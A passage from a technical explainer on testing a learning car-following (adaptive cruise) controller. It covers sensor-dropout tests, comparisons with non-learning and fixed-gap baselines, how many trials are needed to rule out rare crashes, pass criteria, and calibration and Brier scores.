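A harder version of the test removes all readings for one second as the leader starts to brake. This raises the response time to 1.5 s and the minimum safe gap to 63.75 m. A follower at 45 m would crash with or without learning, so failing it would mean the designers had assumed too short a response time.

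If the leader is erratic, its first sharp slowdown will force a follower that has settled 45 m behind to brake within a second. The follower then has half a minute before the next slowdown and needs another 15 m of gap. Driving 1 m/s slower than the leader would add that in 15 s, so it is reasonable to expect the follower to adapt within three slowdowns.

*Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (2026) used a similar test for steering. After roughly three laps, the researchers shifted the steering angle of a small line-following vehicle by a fixed amount. Its performance fell, then recovered to about its original level. A car follower can be less comfortable for a short time while it adapts, but it must keep its minimum gap throughout.

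### Comparing it with the same controller without learning

Each test needs a second run with learning switched off and everything else the same, including the leader's movements and the random sensor errors. Any difference between the two runs then comes from learning, and if both versions crash, the cause is something other than learning.

This comparison can still favor the learning version merely because it keeps a longer gap. A third controller should therefore keep a fixed gap equal to the learning follower's average. If the learning follower keeps 45 m behind the calm driver and 60 m behind the erratic one, for equal times, the fixed gap is 52.5 m. When the erratic driver slows at 3 m/s², a follower at 52.5 m can hold its speed for 1.5 s before reaching its minimum safe gap, while one at 60 m can hold its speed for the full 2 s of the slowdown. The learning version should need less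 hard braking behind the erratic driver than the fixed-gap controller, while taking up the same road space on average.

A test also needs enough trials to catch rare crashes. In *Time Shift Governor-Guided MPC with Collision Cone CBFs* (2025), a simulated leader drove so erratically that it sometimes reversed, and the baseline controller hit it in 6 of 50 trials. A controller that crashes 12% of the time will almost always crash at least once in 50 trials, but one that crashes 1% of the time has a 61% chance of completing all 50 without a crash.

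If about 300 independent runs produce no crash, the tester can be 95% confident that the crash rate is below 1%. Giving each run a 20-minute calm period takes 100 hours of simulated driving per test. The tester could save time by copying the follower's state after one calm period and starting many emergency stops from that copy, but those runs would not be independent, because they would all share whatever the follower had learned by then.

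Ten runs would be a more realistic number on a track. Ten runs without a crash would show only that the crash rate is probably below 26%, so the main purpose of the track runs is to check that the simulation predicts the real car's braking and final gap.

### Measures and pass criteria

The limits below are suggestions for the four tests. They count each emergency stop separately from the ordinary driving before it.

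| Measure | How to calculate it | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Number in 300 emergency stops for each test | None, except where the sensor fault exceeds the assumed response time |
| Spare gap | Actual gap minus the minimum safe gap | Never negative in steady following, and restored after a cut-in or slowdown at least as fast as without learning |
| Loss of a safe plan | Moments when the controller finds no plan that meets its limits | None |
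| Hard braking | Time spent braking above 2 m/s² in ordinary driving | No more than without learning behind the calm leader, and at least 25% less than the fixed-gap version behind the erratic one |
| Average gap | Mean gap behind each leader | Within 10% of the target for that type of leader |
| Speed of adaptation | Slowdowns before the spare gap is large enough | Three at most |
| Effect on traffic | Follower's speed swing divided by the leader's | No more than 1, so that a line of such cars is string stable |
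| Prediction | Agreement between predicted and observed braking | Well calibrated, and more accurate than a prediction for the average driver |

Loss of a safe plan needs its own row because it can happen without a crash. In simulations by Schuurmans and colleagues, a controller that treated its learned probabilities as exact failed to find a plan in 38% of runs when it had very little data.

Predictions are well calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. Suppose the follower gives a 10% chance that the leader will brake harder than 1 m/s² in the next five seconds, and makes this prediction in 240 separate periods. The leader should brake that hard in about 24 of them. A count from 15 to 33 could easily be due to chance, but 60 would mean that the follower seriously underestimates how often the leader brakes.

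Good calibration doesn't show that a follower has learned anything, because one that always predicts the average probability of braking can be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well the predictions separate risky moments from safe ones. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which is 1 if the leader brakes and 0 if not, so lower is better.

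If the leader brakes in 10% of periods, always predicting 10% gives a score of 0.09. A follower that correctly assigns a 40% chance of braking to a fifth of the periods, and 2.5% to the rest, gets a better score of 0.0675. This advantage needs to hold for most of the drivers in the test, because the average can be good even if the follower predicts a few drivers badly.

Emergency stops are too rare for the tester to use these scores to check their predicted probability, but the tester can check that these predictions do not affect the minimum safe gap. One direct method is to replace the learned estimates with values for the gentlest driver the software can represent, which should leave that gap unchanged.
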